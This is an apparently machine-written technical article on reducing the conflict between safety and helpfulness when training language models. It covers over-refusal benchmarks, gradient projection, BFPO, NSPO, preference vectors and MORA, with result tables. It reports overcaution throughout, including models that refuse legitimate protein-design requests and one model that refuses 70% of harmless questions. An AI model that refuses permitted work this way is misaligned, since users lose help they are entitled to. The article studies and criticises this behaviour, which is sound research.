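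Biology has more serious cases. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ mainly in the target. In one set, the user asks for a protein that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin. Even the riskiest request may be legitimate, because a protein that binds to a toxin might be useful as an antidote. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

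The overall refusal rate was a poor guide to how well a model distinguished the levels of risk. Grok 4.20 distinguished them best but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Nine of the 18 frontier models tended to hedge on the riskiest prompts while still giving some help, which a count of refusals misses. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale instead, with a separate grade for responses that leave out key details or offer a safe alternative.

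A partial answer to the snake question might explain how to reach animal control, or ask what happened. Developers could reward such answers directly. DCR and look-alike data don't teach the model when to give them, because DCR has only two groups of prompts and the look-alike data gives full help for every prompt.

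## When safety and helpfulness gradients conflict

Safety training can make a model worse at harmless tasks even when it doesn't refuse them. The model may get a maths problem wrong or answer an ordinary question less well than before. Researchers call this loss of helpfulness or general ability the alignment tax. Unlike over-refusal, it can affect prompts that look nothing like a harmful request.

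The inner-product rule works for whole training objectives as well as for single responses. Write $g_s$ for the gradient that improves a safety objective and $g_h$ for the gradient that improves a helpfulness objective. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_s$ changes the helpfulness objective by about

$$\eta \, \langle g_h, g_s \rangle$$

The safety and helpfulness objectives conflict if the inner product of their gradients is negative. The inner product is the same in either order, so if a safety step makes the model less helpful, a helpfulness step also makes it less safe.

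*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on one goal at a time. The researchers measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and had a judge model compare responses to ordinary requests.

| Training | Harmless replies (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
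|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO on safety pairs | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO on helpfulness pairs | 30.0 | 68.3 |

Safety and helpfulness each improved at the expense of the other. Conflicting gradients would produce this result, but final scores don't show the angle between the gradients at any step.

### Removing the conflicting part

Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (2, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 2). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. The standard remedy is projection, which removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the helpfulness gradient:

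$$g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_h \rangle}{\lVert g_h \rVert^2}\, g_h = (-1, 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2, 0) = (0, 2)$$

The table shows the first-order effect of several possible steps, in units of $\eta$.

| Direction of the step | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gradient, (−1, 2) | +5 | −2 |
| Helpfulness gradient, (2, 0) | −2 | +4 |
| Projected safety gradient, (0, 2) | +4 | 0 |
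| Sum of the two gradients, (1, 2) | +3 | +2 |

The projected step keeps 80% of the safety gain and leaves helpfulness unchanged. In general, projection keeps $1 - c^2$ of the gain, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Here $c$ is −0.45. At −0.9 projection would keep only 19% of the gain, and at −1 it would keep none.

The last row shows that a small step can improve both goals even when the inner product of their gradients is negative, unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A step along the sum of the raw gradients may not improve both, because a much longer gradient can outweigh the other. Dividing each gradient by its length before adding them gives a direction in which a small step will improve both.

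Projection can fail to protect a skill the model has already learned. Suppose the model's maths score is $-x^2$ for some parameter $x$, and earlier training has brought $x$ to 0. The gradient of the score is then zero, so it doesn't conflict with any safety gradient, yet a large enough change in $x$ in either direction will damage the model's maths. The inner product of the two gradients doesn't measure this damage, because the damage comes from curvature.

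### Pairs with two labels

In one common case, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is known without measurement. PKU-SafeRLHF labels its response pairs for both helpfulness and safety. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, response A explains how, and response B refuses. The helpfulness label may favour A, while the safety label favours B. The DPO gradients for the two labels are then proportional to $g_A - g_B$ and $g_B - g_A$. Their cosine similarity is −1, so projection leaves nothing, and if both labels get equal weight, the gradients cancel at the first step.

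The developer has to decide which label wins. SafeDPO, by Geon-Hyeong Kim and colleagues, swaps the two responses if the more helpful one is unsafe and the other is safe. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, use a graded version of this idea. (They are not the Zhang groups behind cooling weights and NPO.) With the margins $M$ and $M_{\text{ref}}$ taken between the more helpful and the less helpful response, their loss, BFPO, is

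$$\big(M - M_{\text{ref}} - T\big)^2, \qquad T = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\, s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_2 - \alpha\right)$$

where $s_1$ is 1 if the more helpful response is safe and 0 if it isn't, and $s_2$ is the same for the less helpful response. With their settings, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the targets are:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target $T$ |
|---|---|---|
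| Safe | Unsafe | +100 |
| Safe | Safe | +50 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −100 |

If both responses are unsafe, training favours the less helpful one, because vague instructions for a crime are less harmful than detailed ones. Each pair now has one preferred response, so its helpfulness and safety labels no longer produce conflicting gradients.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, without the shift $\alpha$, this loss has the same solution as reinforcement learning with the reward

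$$\big(p_{\text{safe}} + E_s\big)\big(p_{\text{help}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that people judge the response safe, $E_s$ is the average of $p_{\text{safe}}$ over the model's responses, and $p_{\text{help}}$ is the probability that people find the response more helpful than another one from the model. The equivalence concerns an average over pairs, so it doesn't guarantee that the reward ranks every pair as the targets do. For example, if $E_s$ is 0.8, an unsafe answer that people always find more helpful gets a reward of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, while a safe refusal that they always find less helpful gets only 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

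The experiments tested the loss on Mistral 7B. The mixed runs used 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. Helpfulness was measured by the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and harmlessness by the share of harmless replies to prompts meant to draw out harmful text.

| Training | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data | 11.0 | 62.9 |
| DPO, safety data | 4.3 | 96.9 |
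| DPO, mixed data | 14.7 | 39.7 |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.2 | 89.8 |
| BFPO, mixed data | 13.3 | 95.2 |
| BFPO without the shift or balanced batches | 15.6 | 88.8 |

BFPO was nearly as safe as DPO trained only on safety data, and its win rate was about three times as high. However, IPO had most of the same advantage over mixed DPO, even though it has one fixed target and ignores the safety of individual responses. The last row leaves out $\alpha$ and the rule that each batch contains equal amounts of safety and helpfulness data. That version was no safer than IPO but somewhat more helpful. The new targets may therefore matter less for safety than the squared loss and balanced batches.

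### Protecting general ability

Training a model to refuse to help build a bomb can make it worse at solving equations, because the two tasks share parameters, even if no label sets one against the other. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on safety labels, and its score on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 75.4% to 62.6%.

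Null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO) applies projection to reinforcement learning. It searches for changes to each layer that would leave the layer's output on general text unchanged, rather than using the gradient of a helpfulness objective.

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices that multiply an input vector. Niu and colleagues run 1,000 examples of commonsense, maths and coding tasks through the original model and record the vectors that enter each matrix $W$. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $K$. If $\Delta K = 0$, adding a change $\Delta$ to $W$ does not alter its output for any of these vectors.

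To find such changes, they compute $KK^\top$ and its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a direction in the input space, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the general text uses that direction. They keep the directions with eigenvalues up to 0.0005, collect them in a matrix $\hat U$, and multiply every safety gradient $G$ by $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. If the discarded directions include everything the general text uses, then $PK = 0$ and

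$$(W - \eta\, G P)K = WK$$

This holds for a step of any size, which avoids the curvature problem described above. It also holds across the whole network, provided training projects every matrix it changes. If the first matrix gives the same output as before, the next one receives the same input, and so on.

The guarantee for safety is weaker. The inner product of the original gradient and the projected one is $\lVert G \hat U \rVert_F^2$, which can't be negative, so a small enough step never makes the safety objective worse, though it may not improve it. Suppose all the general inputs to a layer are multiples of (1, 0). A row (−1, 2) of the safety gradient becomes (0, 2), as in the earlier example. But each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so if the harmful prompts also produced only multiples of (1, 0), projection would remove the whole gradient. NSPO can therefore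 teach refusals only through features that barely occur in general text.

Protecting general ability also depends on assumptions. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats those below 0.0005 as zero, which makes the result approximate. The protection covers 1,000 examples, and extends to other text only if that text uses the same directions. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps. Suppose a protected input is (2, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −2), so their inner product is zero. If Adam rescales the gradient, its first step goes along (1, −1), which has an inner product of 1 with the protected input.

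The table gives results for Llama 3 8B and then Qwen2.5 7B. The first two columns show the percentage of harmful responses on two sets of harmful requests, and the others show performance on maths and instruction-following.

| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 / 13.8 | 34.2 / 41.9 | 75.4 / 81.7 | 27.6 / 74.8 | 96.2 / 94.4 |
| DPO, safety labels | 5.7 / 18.3 | 14.8 / 40.9 | 62.6 / 80.7 | 22.9 / 74.3 | 93.6 / 94.5 |
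| W-DOOR | 2.8 / 0.5 | 30.5 / 15.0 | 71.1 / 57.9 | 20.1 / 37.2 | 91.6 / 76.0 |
| BFPO | 4.2 / 11.3 | 29.7 / 34.3 | 78.3 / 83.9 | 28.1 / 74.6 | 97.2 / 95.2 |
| NSPO | 0.2 / 0.5 | 16.8 / 19.5 | 76.4 / 82.0 | 27.1 / 75.1 | 93.2 / 94.3 |

NSPO made both models much safer and kept nearly all their maths ability. BFPO preserved general ability slightly better, but left far more responses harmful. W-DOOR halved Qwen's score on MATH, a much larger loss than Zhao and colleagues saw on general tests in their own experiments.

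NSPO's biggest loss was on AlpacaEval, where Llama's score dropped by 2.9 points. Some of the protected examples came from GSM8K and from AlpacaFarm, the project on which AlpacaEval is based, so GSM8K and AlpacaEval favour the method. MATH is a fairer check, and the results there are just as good. However, none of the 14 benchmarks measures over-refusal, and nothing in the method protects harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

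The most informative comparison changes only the constraint. GRPO without its usual KL penalty for drifting from the reference model made Qwen safe but greatly reduced its general ability. With the penalty, Qwen kept its general ability but was much less safe. NSPO did well on both. The weaker safety result with the penalty makes sense because GRPO computes the penalty on its own training samples, which here all answer safety prompts, so it resists the changes the developer wants. A KL penalty on maths and coding text would have been a stronger baseline, but the ablation doesn't include one. The strength of the penalty is also unclear, since the paper gives its coefficient as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another.

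The choice of protected text made surprisingly little difference. Qwen scored 83.2% on GSM8K with directions taken from code alone and 82.9% with directions taken from maths alone. Raising the eigenvalue cut-off a hundredfold changed its GSM8K and MMLU scores by less than 0.2 points. Different kinds of general text may share most of their directions, which would help the method.

Niu and colleagues blame the alignment tax on the safety gradient, but they don't report its angle to the gradients on general tasks or how much of it remains after projection. The scores show that enough remained, at least for models that already refused most of these requests.

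### Combining separately trained changes

Instead of adjusting each step, a developer can train for each goal separately and combine the resulting parameter changes. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, start from one SFT model and use DPO to train four copies. One learns to be helpful and another, trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, learns to be unhelpful. The other two learn to be harmless and harmful. Subtracting the parameters of the bad copy from those of the good one gives a preference vector:

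$$\phi_{\text{helpful}} = \theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}, \qquad \phi_{\text{harmless}} = \theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}}$$

The final model is the SFT model plus both vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient. A developer can change the coefficients afterwards without more training.

For very short training runs, this is the same as adding the two gradients. In the earlier example, the sum (1, 2) improves both goals. A coefficient of 1.5 on helpfulness gives (2, 2), which lowers the safety gain from 3 to 2 and raises the helpfulness gain from 2 to 4. The combination lets the developer choose the balance after seeing the results, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

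Swapping the labels exactly reverses the first DPO step, so at that point subtracting the bad copy's change would only double the good copy's change. Over a full run, the two changes stop being exact opposites. For the opposite versions of each preference, Liang and colleagues measured cosine similarities between −0.47 and −0.71, where −1 would mean exact opposites. These figures don't describe the angle between helpfulness and harmlessness. They then compared the full vectors with a version that adds only the changes from the two good copies. The scores come from models trained on human preferences, and higher is better.

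| Model | Helpfulness, good copies only | Helpfulness, full vectors | Harmlessness, good copies only | Harmlessness, full vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 3.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 2.47 |

The full vectors performed better in every comparison, but they are also longer. If the good and bad changes have equal lengths, the measured cosines imply that their difference is about 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as either one. Part of the gain may therefore come from moving further. A fair control would multiply the good-only changes by the same factor.

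The next table compares preference vectors with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and rated how far the model refused harmless factual questions. Reward Soup averages two models trained separately by reinforcement learning, and Safe-RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. "Safe-first DPO" uses the helpfulness label only if both responses are safe, much like SafeDPO's rule.

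| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9 |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2 |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5 |
| Safe-first DPO | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7 |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1 |

Models built with preference vectors gave the most helpful answers, were nearly as harmless as those trained with reinforcement learning, and refused about half as often. Training took 4 hours, compared with 19 for Safe-RLHF and 31 for Reward Soup.

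BFPO looks much less safe here than in its own paper. Liang and colleagues rewrote its loss in the form of DPO, which removes the fixed targets. This change could explain the poor score, because switching from DPO to a loss with a fixed target produced most of the gain in harmlessness in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

When Liang and colleagues built the vectors with PPO instead of DPO, the 8B model's scores from the preference models rose to 2.47 for helpfulness and 5.93 for harmlessness. But the model also refused 70% of harmless questions, up from 10%. A model's helpfulness score can evidently rise while it becomes useless for many ordinary questions, which is a reason to distrust any study of this trade-off that reports only average helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

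The vectors still interfere with each other. Adding two more, for counselling skills and honesty, lowered the 3B model's helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01 and its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. Both remained well above the starting model's scores of 0.25 and −2.27.

### Changing the prompts

Huang and colleagues argue that methods like these address the wrong part of the problem, because the limit lies in the prompts. If a prompt contains only a harmful request, the safe response is usually a short refusal, and no amount of sampling or weighting will turn it into a helpful answer.

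They tested this by drawing 16, 32 or 64 answers per prompt and choosing DPO pairs from them. On harmful prompts, over 30% of the answers got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, however many they drew. With 16 answers per prompt, training on a mixture of safety and helpfulness prompts gave 99.5% harmless replies and a helpfulness win rate of 54.4%. With 64, the figures were 99.4% and 54.3%.

Both figures are better than the starting model's and better than those for DPO on safety pairs alone, so they are hardly evidence of a strict trade-off. But the win rate is well below the 68.3% from DPO on helpfulness pairs, and extra samples didn't close the gap.

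Part of the limit comes from the definition of helpfulness, because the judge is instructed not to mark an answer down for being illegal or dangerous. Working instructions for a bomb therefore count as helpful and a refusal doesn't, so no response to a request for them can score well on both helpfulness and safety.

One remedy, multi-objective reward assimilation (MORA), rewrites the prompts. It starts from harmful prompts whose answers have an average helpfulness score below 3.5 and pairs each with a random harmless request. A language model then writes four versions of a message containing both requests. In one example, the user asks how to get a neighbour's legally parked car towed and also about the distorted thoughts that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to correct. A good response declines the first request and answers the second.

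The model being trained answers each version eight times. A safety classifier labels the answers, a reward model scores them, and the pipeline discards any version whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, it picks the version with the largest score gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one, and uses these as the preferred and dispreferred responses. A single positive gradient now rewards refusing and helping in the same text. A blanket refusal never gets a penalty, because the dispreferred response is always unsafe, but a more useful safe answer tends to score higher and become the preferred response instead.

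Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these pairs and trained on both goals together. RSDPO-W selects pairs of the model's own answers whose rewards differ widely, and MO-ODPO puts the desired balance between the goals in the prompt.

| Training | Harmless replies (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| RSDPO-W | 94.0 | 70.1 |
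| MO-ODPO | 95.0 | 69.1 |
| MORA | 96.5 | 79.1 |

MORA also beat OrthAlign, a method related to NSPO that confines the updates for different goals to perpendicular subspaces. In Llama 3 runs that also trained truthfulness, MORA reached 99.7% harmless replies and a 76.6% win rate, compared with 87.3% and 71.6% for OrthAlign.

These results are strong, but they don't isolate the effect of the prompts. MORA's new pairs come from the model's own answers and have a large reward gap, while plain DPO and most of the other methods used public responses. The right control would apply the same selection to the same harmful prompts without the added harmless request. The runs with 16 to 64 answers come close, but they used a different helpfulness dataset. In the examples of ordinary and mixed requests that Huang and colleagues print, MORA's answers are also much longer than the original model's, and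 judge models often give longer answers higher scores.

Some conflict remained even with the new prompts. When the model trained on safety first and helpfulness second, it gave 99.3% harmless replies and had a win rate of 73.2%. In the opposite order, the figures were 99.8% and 64.4%. Huang and colleagues describe the method as robust to training order, but the difference of about 9 points in win rate suggests that the second stage still undid part of the first.

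### Gradients, data or goals

When ordinary safety training reduces a model's general ability, the loss looks mostly like a side effect of gradients changing shared parameters. The goals don't compete, since a model can refuse to help with a bomb and still solve equations. NSPO preserved the maths scores of both models without adding any maths to the training data, which suggests that developers can largely prevent the loss.

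For the quality of everyday answers, the data seem to matter more. With the same algorithm, DPO on a mixture, results ranged from 56% harmless replies and a 71% win rate to 99.5% harmless replies and a 54% win rate, depending on the training pairs. Because the trade-off varies this much with the training set, it can't be a fixed property of the two goals. These results don't prove Huang and colleagues' narrower claim about prompts, because the responses changed too.

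Safety and helpfulness conflict when a person would find a harmful answer useful. The helpfulness label rewards the answer and the safety label penalises it, so their gradients are exactly opposite, and neither projection nor more data will reconcile them. Many such cases are easy to settle, since few developers want to reward a model for explaining how to build a bomb, but requests with unclear intent are hard to settle.

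Measuring the angle between the gradients directly would test this division. Chen and colleagues came closest with gradients from Llama 2, but they compared refusing with helping on prompts that resemble harmful ones. A better experiment would record the cosine between the safety gradient and the gradients for maths, code and everyday questions throughout a training run. Values near −1 would mean the goals or their labels are opposed. Moderately negative values would mean projection or a better mixture should help. Values near zero alongside falling test scores would suggest curvature, which the inner product doesn't measure.
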